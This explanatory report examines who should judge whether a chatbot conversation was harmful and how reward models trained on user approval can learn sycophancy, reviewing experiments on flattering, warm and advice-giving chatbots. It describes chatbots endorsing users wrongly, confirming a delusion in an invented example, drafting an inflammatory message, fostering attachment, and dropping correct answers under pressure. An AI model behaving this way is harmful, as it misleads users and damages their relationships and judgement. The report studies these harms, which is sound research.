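# Who decides that a chatbot conversation was harmful: the user at the time, the user later, or an observer

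## The four sources of harm labels and how a reward model uses them

People talk to AI chatbots about quarrels, illnesses, debts and fears, and some of these conversations leave them worse off. A *harm label* is a judgement that a conversation, or a single reply in it, was harmful or harmless. Researchers collect these labels to estimate how often chatbots harm users. Companies that build chatbots use similar judgements in training to shape the behaviour of the underlying large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text by processing vast amounts of it. The label can come from the user as the conversation ends, from the same user some weeks later, from a mental health professional who reads the transcript, or from an automated classifier. These sources often disagree, so the choice of source affects what the chatbot learns.

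An *immediate rating* is the user's own judgement of whether they liked the conversation, given during or right after it, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and sometimes as a satisfaction score. Users know things that the transcript doesn't contain, such as what they hoped to get out of the conversation and how much of the story they left out, but they don't yet know what will happen when they act on what the chatbot said. Ratings cost the company almost nothing to collect, but the users who give them may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and warns that the rated conversations may over-represent problematic ones. Each rating in that study also covered a whole conversation, so it doesn't show which reply the user liked.

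A *retrospective rating* comes from asking the same user again, after they have acted on the conversation or learned how things turned out, whether they stand by it. The user can now take into account whatever they have learned about the outcome. These ratings are hard to collect because somebody has to find the user again, and some users will have lost interest or forgotten the details. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that chatbot companies rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the original problem.

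A *clinician label* is a trained mental health professional's judgement of whether a transcript or reply meets a professional standard. The clinician brings training and distance, but has only text to judge, without the body language, posture and long history with the patient that clinicians normally draw on. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate chatbot replies to invented mental health prompts. One psychiatrist described having to imagine the person who would receive the reply, and added that another rater might imagine somebody different. The work is also slow. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, each psychiatrist scored 360 single replies on eight five-point scales, for a total of 8,640 scores across the three of them. Whole conversations would probably take longer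 to rate, since some of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe ran to more than 200 exchanges.

A *classifier label* is the judgement of an automated system, and its main advantage is volume. Today that system is usually an *LLM judge*, a language model given a written rubric for what counts as harmful and how severe it is. Sharma and colleagues used such a system on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales and, where it found at least moderate potential for harm, checked the text for signs that the harm had occurred. No team of clinicians could read that many conversations, and few users would want clinicians to read theirs. The classifier works from the same text as a clinician would,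 but its label shows only whether the conversation matches the rubric. Because people write the rubric and may define harm badly, a classifier can apply it perfectly and still be wrong about harm.

An *observer* is any person or program, other than the user, that labels the conversation. Clinicians and classifiers are both observers, and so are the lay people whom companies hire to compare replies. Like the user, these lay people do not know the outcome, but it does not affect them.

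### Two invented conversations

Ruth has fallen out with her sister over their father's care. She asks a chatbot to write a message that will finally make her sister listen. The chatbot drafts one accusing the sister of years of selfishness and tells Ruth to send it that evening. Ruth replies that it is perfect, taps the thumbs-up and sends it. Her sister stops answering her calls. A week later, Ruth regrets sending the message, which no longer sounds to her like something she would write.

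Colin falsely believes that his neighbours and employer are working together to watch him. His evidence is a van that parks outside and a phone battery that drains too quickly. The chatbot tells him the pattern is real, he is right to trust his instincts, and he should keep a record of further signs. Colin gives the reply a thumbs-up. Over the next month he stops seeing a friend who doubted him, and when a researcher asks about the conversation, he says the chatbot was the only one who took him seriously.

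| Source of the label | Ruth's conversation | Colin's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Harmless: thumbs-up | Harmless: thumbs-up |
| Retrospective rating | Harmful: she regrets sending the message | Harmless: he is grateful |
| Clinician label | Harmful: the draft inflames a family dispute, and the chatbot never asks what Ruth wants from her sister | Harmful: the reply confirms what looks like a delusion |
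| Classifier label | Harmless: one request for help with one message, graded mild | Harmful: graded severe |

The observers' labels here are stipulations, and another clinician might well not flag Ruth's conversation. The classifier's grades follow the rubric of Sharma and colleagues fairly closely. Under that rubric, handing over decisions is "mild" when a user asks for direction on a minor decision but keeps the final say, and "moderate" when the user regularly asks the chatbot what to do. Distorting reality is "severe" when the chatbot confirms delusional beliefs. A stricter rubric would flag Ruth's conversation as well.

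Later regret would reveal the harm in Ruth's case but not in Colin's. To regret something, a person has to find out that it went wrong, and Ruth found out because her sister went silent. Colin is harder to reach because he can treat anyone who contradicts him as part of the plot. Waiting longer before asking him would not help, and he might rate the conversation even more warmly. Sharma and colleagues found both patterns among real users of Claude. So when a user rates a conversation as fine both at the time and later, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conversation may have damaged the judgement behind the second rating.

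### Dissatisfaction, harm potential and actual harm

The judges in the table disagree partly because they are not all judging the same thing. A thumbs-down records dissatisfaction, and people can be dissatisfied with what does them good. In *Clinicians' Perspectives on Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, Bystedt, Rozental and colleagues (2014) surveyed 74 clinicians, most of them cognitive behaviour therapists, and many described treatments that make patients feel worse for a while. A patient who confronts a feared situation as part of therapy will probably become more anxious at first, and therapists accept this because they expect a long-term benefit. Similarly, if the chatbot had told Ruth to sleep on it, she might have tapped the thumbs-down. Dissatisfaction is therefore a poor measure of harm, but it can lead to harm. The clinicians added that patients who are not ready for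 the discomfort may quit, and may be less willing to look for help again.

*Harm potential* is a feature of the transcript that makes harm more likely. Sharma and colleagues mainly measured this, because a transcript seldom shows what users truly value or what they went on to do. They draw a comparison with a doctor, whose control over the patient's prescriptions and much of the patient's understanding of the illness creates the potential for harm even if the doctor never abuses it. In Colin's case, the potential is in the transcript as soon as the chatbot confirms the plot, and a clinician can mark it before Colin has done anything.

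*Actual harm* is a bad effect on the person. It is much harder to establish because it depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. Ruth might have written an angrier message by herself, and Colin's belief might have hardened without any chatbot. Psychotherapy researchers know this difficulty well. Bystedt and colleagues quote an older definition of a "negative outcome" as a significant and lasting decline in a patient's functioning, deliberately worded to leave open whether the therapy caused the decline.

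Retrospective ratings come closest to measuring actual harm, but they also reflect luck. Suppose that Ruth's sister had read the message, burst into tears and apologised. Ruth's retrospective rating would be very positive, even though the transcript and its harm potential would be the same. Such luck should mostly average out over thousands of conversations, but a training set contains labels on individual conversations, where it does not average out.

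Transcripts contain some traces of actual harm. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier to find expressions of regret and actions that users took on false premises. They acknowledge that it misses everyone who acts on the advice, regrets it and never returns to tell the chatbot. If Ruth had never returned to the conversation after sending her message, it would look like a success in the company's logs.

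### The same dispute in psychotherapy

Strupp and Hadley (1977), in *A tripartite model of mental health and therapeutic outcomes*, proposed that three parties have a legitimate interest in the outcome of psychotherapy and judge it by different standards. Clients judge by whether they feel well, society by whether the client behaves acceptably and meets their obligations, and the professional by whether the client functions soundly according to some theory of personality. If each party judges the outcome either good or bad, eight combinations are possible, and only two are unanimous. A therapy can leave a client happier but, in the professional's judgment, sicker. More careful measurement would not remove that disagreement, because the parties want different things.

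More recent research partly supports this. *Consensus derived client outcomes and clinician actions* reports a Delphi study, which polls panels of people in successive rounds, about online chat services for young people. In the second round, 81% of the young people rated "goals, answers and direction" as a very important or essential outcome, compared with 55% of the clinicians. Some of the patients interviewed for *Patients’ and clinicians’ perspectives on relevant treatment outcomes in depression* likewise felt that their own goals did not always match those of their clinician or of society, and some thought that clinicians relied too much on severity scales. But the Delphi panels also agreed on a good deal. For example, 91% of the young people and all of the clinicians supported "feeling heard and validated" as an outcome. Colin felt heard and validated too, but an outcome that is widely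 endorsed for conversations with trained counsellors can be a bad sign when the listener will validate anything.

Clinicians' record gives some reason for caution about letting a professional make the final decision on harm. Bystedt and colleagues describe a study in which 14 clinicians tried to recognise, by clinical judgement alone, which of their own patients were deteriorating. They recognised 21% of the cases. The group was small, and spotting decline in a patient is a different task from spotting a bad reply in a transcript, but these clinicians missed most cases even though they knew the patients.

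None of the four sources of labels obviously represents society. Ruth's sister received the message, and Colin's neighbours may one day have to deal with his suspicions, but they will never get to rate the conversations. Their interests count only if a clinician considers them or the author of a rubric includes them.

### Measuring how far two judges agree

Studies that compare judges report the agreement between them, or *inter-rater reliability*, in several ways, and the choice of measure makes a large difference when harm is rare. Suppose that users and a clinician label the same 100 conversations. The users flag 5 as harmful and the clinician flags 15, including 4 that the users also flagged. Only the users flag 1 conversation, only the clinician flags 11, and neither flags the other 84.

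The judges gave the same label to 4 + 84 = 88 conversations, so raw agreement is 88%. That is only slightly more than if the user panel had never flagged anything, in which case it would have agreed with the clinician on 85. Most conversations look harmless to everyone, so judges who flag a few at random will agree most of the time. The agreement expected by chance is the probability that both flag a conversation plus the probability that neither does: 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.815, or 81.5%.

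*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges actually filled:

kappa = (0.88 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815) = 0.065 / 0.185 ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The panel that never flags anything scores 0, even though its raw agreement is 85%.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On these 100 conversations it is about 0.34. Alpha also works with more than two judges and with graded scales, and it falls below zero when judges disagree more than expected by chance. For graded scores, researchers often prefer the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. An ICC of 0.30 would mean that 70% of the variation comes from the raters and from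 error. Jafari and colleagues apply the usual thresholds, under which an ICC below 0.40 is poor, an ICC of 0.75 or more is excellent, and an alpha below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions.

These numbers can't show which judge is right. Calculating a judge's *sensitivity* (the share of truly harmful cases the judge flags) or *specificity* (the share of harmless cases the judge leaves alone) requires first deciding what counts as truly harmful. With the same counts, the users have a sensitivity of 27% (4 out of 15) if the clinician's labels are treated as the truth, while the clinician has a sensitivity of 80%, with 11 false alarms, if the users' labels are. A study's report of how well a classifier "detects harm" depends on the same choice, so readers need to know whose labels the study used as the truth.

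### From comparisons to a reward model

Companies usually use harm labels to train a chatbot indirectly, through a second model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two or more replies to the same prompt and indicate which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model* (some papers call it a preference model), which gives any reply a numerical score. The chatbot then produces new replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers use the reward model for this step because people could not score that many replies themselves. Sharma and colleagues note that companies now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications of good behaviour, although human feedback remains central.

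The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of replies A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 point for A gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training searches for the scores that make people's choices most probable. Each comparison raises the preferred reply's score and lowers the rejected reply's. The less likely the choice was under the current scores, the larger the change.

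Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 10 points to every reply's score would change nothing, and no particular score means "harmless". If both candidate replies to Colin confirm that his neighbours are spying on him, the rater must still pick one, and the reward model learns which confirmation people prefer.

The formula also has no term for when the comparison was made or who made it. A training example consists of a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. Suppose reply A is the angry message that the chatbot drafted for Ruth, and reply B suggests that she wait a day and think about what she wants from her sister. If 80 out of 100 users in Ruth's position prefer A on the spot, the best-fitting scores put A ahead by 1.39 points. If the same 100 people compare the replies again a week later and only 30 still prefer A, B leads by 0.85. If a developer pools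 the two sets of answers, A wins 110 of 200 comparisons and leads by 0.20, a mild preference for A that doesn't match the users' view at either time. Pooling clinicians with users, or clinicians who disagree with each other, would blend their standards in the same way.

Both on the day and a month later, Colin prefers the reply that confirms the plot to one that offers an ordinary explanation for the van, so a reward model trained on either of his ratings will score the first reply higher. A clinician would rank them the other way around. A developer could record who made each comparison and when, and fit a separate reward model for each kind of judge, but would then have to decide which one to train the chatbot with.

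In practice, the choice between these labels already depends largely on cost. Anderson and colleagues observe that single-session comparisons are cheap to collect and easy to optimise, whereas outcomes such as regret appear late and rarely. These outcomes can also be hard to trace to a particular reply. Ruth received only one draft, so it is clear what she regrets, but a user who regrets a conversation of forty replies may not know which of them did the damage. Machine learning researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. It gets worse as the delay grows, so developers tend to train on whatever signal is plentiful, which is usually the user's approval in the moment. Researchers have since shown that a model trained on this approval can learn to please users in ways that harm them.

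## Controlled experiments: what users approve of and what it does to them

Training a chatbot on users' approval makes sense only if people tend to approve of what is good for them. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to chatbots that differ in one respect, such as how readily they agree with the user. They collect immediate ratings and also measure other outcomes for the same people, such as what they intend to do about a quarrel or how they feel a month later. Nobody can observe what Ruth would have written to her sister without the chatbot. But if 400 people in her position are randomly assigned to an agreeable chatbot and 400 others to a critical one, the two groups should be much alike at the start. If they differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the chatbots caused the difference.

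### Agreeable advice about quarrels

The experiments closest to Ruth's case concern *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or the situation don't warrant it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

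The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from such posts and read a single reply, which either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel they had had and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other did not. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

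| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic group | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied (801 people) | Real quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The gap in willingness to repair was 1.45 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.49 in the live chat. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to real use, which the live chat resembles much more closely. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. In the non-sycophantic condition 75% of them apologised or admitted fault, against 50% in the sycophantic condition. Writing a letter for researchers is easier than apologising in person, but it is still a measure of behaviour rather than stated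 willingness.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Some described the chatbot as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their views. People who believed an AI had written the reply rated it lower than people who believed a person had, but it swayed their judgement just as much. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to score sycophantic replies highly. These ratings were answers to survey questions, though, and may differ from the thumbs-ups people give when using a chatbot for their own purposes.

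The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the user had done, rather than merely withholding praise. Cheng and colleagues had no group that received no reply. They also had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took "neutral" replies as tacit approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object that this design can't show how people would have behaved without AI advice. The agreeable replies may have made people less likely to apologise, or the critical ones may have made them more likely to.

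A study of 1,099 people in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the 28% and the 10% came from the critical replies. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in conflict scenarios. After one conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than users of the neutral one did, and they were no worse at seeing that person's side. Blame and perspective-taking are different from willingness to apologise, so this doesn't refute the earlier result.

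### Whether a missing apology harms the user

Cheng and colleagues call the effects of sycophancy harmful, but when it keeps a user from apologizing, the first person to lose is the one owed the apology. In Strupp and Hadley's scheme for judging psychotherapy, that would count as harm from society's point of view. The client might see no harm, since someone who leaves a quarrel convinced of being right may feel perfectly well.

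One argument for counting it as harm to the user is that the chatbot misled them. In the imagined disputes, the forum had already judged the user to be wrong, so a participant who became surer of being right moved away from the best available verdict. Philosophers have long debated whether that is bad for a person who never finds out, and people who think that only feelings matter to well-being will say it isn't. Another argument is that most people need their friends and family, and can lose them over a quarrel that nobody repairs. This is plausible, but the experiments ended too early to test it. They measured what participants intended to do, and did not track who apologised or whether the relationships recovered.

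Both arguments are weaker for the live chat. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they steered participants towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes quarrels, partly to spare them distress. No forum had voted on these quarrels, and some participants had presumably been in the right. Some people also apologise too readily. A woman whose partner blames her for everything might be better off if a chatbot takes her side, but she would still count towards the 10% fall in willingness to repair.

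So the fall in willingness to apologise is evidence of harm potential, and fairly good evidence in the imagined disputes, where the user was probably at fault. It is not yet evidence of actual harm to the user. A developer might still want to discourage such replies for the sake of the other person in the dispute. The label is then meant to protect someone who took no part in the conversation, and the user's own ratings, whether given at the time or later, are the wrong source for it.

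### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with an outcome that concerns the user more directly. They assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot at all. The chatbot users were asked to have 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks, and about 84% completed all of them. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do harm there.

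Throughout the trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than users of the neutral chatbot did, found the conversations more helpful and were more willing to act on the advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions.

Meanwhile, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations (*Cohen's d*), so a randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The sycophantic group saw other people just as much as before, but felt only 0.13 points better understood by people than by the chatbot, compared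 with 0.56 points in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

This is a better candidate for harm to the user than a missing apology, since it is the users' own report about their lives. But the effect was small, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. Only one of their four main outcomes clearly differed between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They did not become less humble about their opinions, feel less understood by other people, or rate themselves more highly against the average person. The groups' emotional well-being did not differ either.

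A separate experiment with 500 people resembled the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Participants talked briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A comparison that records only which chatbot people chose would not capture this difference.

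### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

Users can approve of a chatbot's warmth even when it doesn't agree with them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour: jokes, simulated emotions, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They controlled this behaviour with a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. By changing the amount, they made five versions of one chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks, on either personal or political topics.

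After the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, at the end of the month, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer versions and grown to like the colder ones. They never found the warmer versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate people's long-run approval of such behaviour.

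The warmer versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones, and this benefit also faded. After four weeks there was no detectable difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined). But users of the warmer versions had become more attached. They reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and the gap widened over the weeks. They were also keener on having an AI companion in future, although they felt less understood by the chatbot over time.

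The researchers looked for people who grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. They estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who use a warmer version instead of a colder one, and one for every 11 when the conversations are also personal instead of political. It would be premature to call these people harmed, since four weeks produced no measurable damage to health. Attachment that brings nothing in return is still a poor result, and it could not be detected from the approval scores, in which people rated the product as more engaging.

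In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The chatbot's warmth had no effect on their health or on their wish for an AI companion. Single-session experiments, including all three by Cheng and colleagues, would therefore miss this kind of attachment.

After a month of personal conversations, people's emotional health was slightly worse than after a month of political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. It was no worse than in the group that had talked to the chatbot only once, but the people who discussed politics had improved. Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations may carry an opportunity cost, though the comparison between topics is less secure because they did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

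### Advice that people follow without feeling better

Warm or flattering chatbots might be a special case. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines ordinary advice. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to report whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and how they were doing.

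Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received tips from the chatbot. People followed advice about serious matters nearly as readily as advice about trivial ones, and 62% of those with the most severe problems reported acting on it. These are self-reports, and some participants may have misremembered or tried to please the researchers. If the figures are roughly right, bad advice from a chatbot has a good chance of being followed.

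Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. A label based on how users feel at the end would have counted against the conversations about problems because of a temporary effect. Therapists in Bystedt and colleagues' survey described the same pattern in treatments that are uncomfortable at first.

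In the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues also asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better. People who had followed it scored about 1 point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The difference was just as large among people who had been given tips about their hobbies, so it isn't good evidence that the advice itself worked. Perhaps acting on any suggestion makes people feel a little better, or people who act on suggestions were about to feel better anyway. Without a control group, a retrospective rating can't separate these explanations from an effect of the advice itself, even when the user answers honestly and knows how things turned out.

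An AI product can do somewhat better when its developers aim directly at well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Flourish, a mental health app. Users became calmer over time and avoided the control group's decline on another measure of positive mood, but their energy did not change. The gains were very small, at about 0.04 on a standardised scale, so they do little to change the overall finding of Luettgau and colleagues' trial.

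### Accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both the accuracy of AI assistants and how users rated them. They instructed one model to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth version without special instructions. They tested the accuracy of all four on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, each with one of the assistants, and rated it on five-point scales. Another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on two emails.

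| Version of the assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, relative to objective version | Satisfaction, relative to objective version | Improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | +0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | +0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | +0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | +0.24 |

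Users found the most accurate assistant the least respectful and the least satisfying, although it had been instructed to be respectful. They rated the other three about equally, even though accuracy ranged from 60% to 9% among them. After allowing for the quality of people's first drafts, Naveed and Fain detected no difference in the final emails, so preferring a sycophantic assistant did not measurably worsen users' writing in this task.

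The gap is limited evidence against users' ratings, because users never saw the errors. The accuracy figures come from factual questions, but users rated discussions of contested policies, which have no agreed correct answer. Users who noticed the assistant abandoning a correct answer might well have rated it lower. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed. The study does show that satisfaction ratings from ordinary conversations can fail to reflect a very large difference in reliability.

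Users of the objective assistant also lost confidence in their opinions more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the uninstructed version, though the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline. Losing some confidence about plastics policy could be a healthy response to a good counterargument. If it also makes the conversation less pleasant, users would approve less of an assistant that gave good counterarguments.

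Harm is easier to see when the task has a correct answer and the user relies on the assistant to find it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices debugged machine learning programs with an AI assistant. The highly sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions, encouraged them to rely on it too much and led to poor results. Most of the novices did not notice that it was sycophantic. The harm can still be judged by their own goal, which was to fix the program.

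### How much flattery users notice

Several experiments suggest that people don't always prefer more flattery. If they did, a chatbot trained on their approval would become ever more flattering. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote five levels of reply to conflicts at work and in private life: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic", which glorified the user. About 1,000 people, split between the work and private conflicts, read a series of scenarios and rated the replies.

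Participants could tell the levels of sycophancy apart, and saw the biggest jump between affirmative and sycophantic replies. They trusted the AI more and thought it more competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative than when they were critical, but both ratings fell once the replies became plainly sycophantic. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, except that it rose again at the most extreme level in private conflicts about relationships, like Ruth's. People in such conflicts may take lavish support as kindness.

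This can be reconciled with Cheng and colleagues' finding that participants preferred sycophantic replies, because their experiment compared only two kinds of reply, and the alternative was disapproval. If approval rises from critical replies to affirmative ones and then drops, an endorsing reply past the peak can still be preferred to a critical one. The two studies also put people in different positions. Yu and Rau's participants were close to being observers, since they judged written replies to invented conflicts and, because they read several, may have compared them. It is probably harder to spot flattery about one's own quarrel in the middle of a conversation. Whether lay people also notice when a reply endorses a dangerous belief is a separate question.

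Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar limit in live conversations, and their results are the strongest challenge to the idea that sycophancy makes people decide badly. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided after no conversation, after about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after the same time with a version told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

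The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet after talking to it, people with opposite leanings made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a conversation. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected such a chatbot to drive these people further apart. Accuracy also improved in tasks with a correct answer. Users apparently learned from the opposing considerations, even though there were fewer of them. With the more sycophantic chatbot, where the supporting share rose to 77%, the convergence almost disappeared, but people ended up no further apart than if they had decided alone.

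Participants also liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. In this experiment, then, users preferred the version that was better for them, though a reward model would need a great many ratings to detect differences that small. It is also unclear how far the finding extends to personal advice, because the decisions involved at most a few dollars or were hypothetical, and few people's self-image depends much on a company's future earnings.

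Kirk and colleagues found that users also have a limit for warmth, since participants liked the moderately relationship-seeking chatbot best and were put off by the warmest version. Naveed and Fain's ratings stayed flat beyond the level of the ordinary assistant. These results make it unlikely that training on approval would produce boundless flattery, because users object at some point. But the most popular level is not necessarily safe. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship also peaked at moderate warmth, and the typical chatbot released in 2025 was already closer to that level than to any other they tested. A developer who followed users' preferences would therefore avoid the warmest version but choose the one that people found hardest to give up.

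### Harms that are too rare or too slow for a trial

These experiments are the best evidence that chatbots cause changes in their users, because they assign people at random, but they are too small to rule out rare, severe harms. Even if none of the 2,302 people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial had developed a delusion or attempted suicide because of the chatbot, by a standard statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,302, or about 0.13%. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users, and 0.13% of them is 1.3 million people.

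Trials can also miss more common harms. In the same trial, between 6% and 8% of people in each group had clinically meaningful worsening of depression or anxiety by the follow-up, with similar rates whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. But the trial had nine groups of roughly equal size, so the hobby group had only about 250 people. The trial could easily have missed an increase from 7% to 10% caused by the advice.

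The worst cases are even harder to study because researchers have an ethical duty to protect participants from the replies most likely to hurt them. Luettgau and colleagues ran every message through a classifier and replaced those it flagged. They estimate that without this filter, just under 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot had escalated the emotional content of some conversations in a small pilot, so the researchers rewrote its instructions before the trial to prevent this. These precautions were clearly right, but they made the chatbots safer than they would otherwise have been. The trials also recruited from the general population, where few people are likely to be in Colin's state of mind.

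Another limit is that the experiments were short. Akbulut and colleagues found that people's views of how competent, useful and close the chatbot was depended more on repeated use than on whether it adapted to them personally. Five days is enough to see such a shift begin, and the four weeks of Kirk and colleagues' trial were enough to see enjoyment and attachment diverge. Neither study could show whether somebody drifts away from friends over a year. Keeping people on an assigned chatbot for that long would be expensive, and it would be indefensible if the chatbot seemed to be hurting them.

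Researchers usually have to give up random assignment to study longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But users chose how much to rely on a chatbot, and those whose friendships were already fading may have relied on it more. Almost two thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for this relies on assumptions about those people.

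## Follow-up studies: asking the same users again

The experiments on flattery and warmth mostly compared different groups of people. They can show that an agreeable chatbot leaves users less willing to apologise than a critical one does, but not whether a user like Ruth would later take back her thumbs-up. To learn that, researchers have to ask the same user about the same conversation again. Few have done this, and the study that did it most directly had only eight participants.

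### When to ask and what to show

The simplest way to collect a retrospective rating is to wait a fixed time. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs about a breakup. Right after the session, 61.7% of its users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of a control group that only filled in surveys. Among those who answered again seven days later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%, so the favourable judgement mostly lasted. But no single delay suits every conversation, because people find out within an hour whether a recipe works, and perhaps only after years whether they should have changed careers.

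The alternative is to wait for an event, such as an email showing that the user has acted on the advice, before asking again. Researchers then ask closer to the time when the user has something new to report, but they need software that can recognise the event and users who will let it monitor them.

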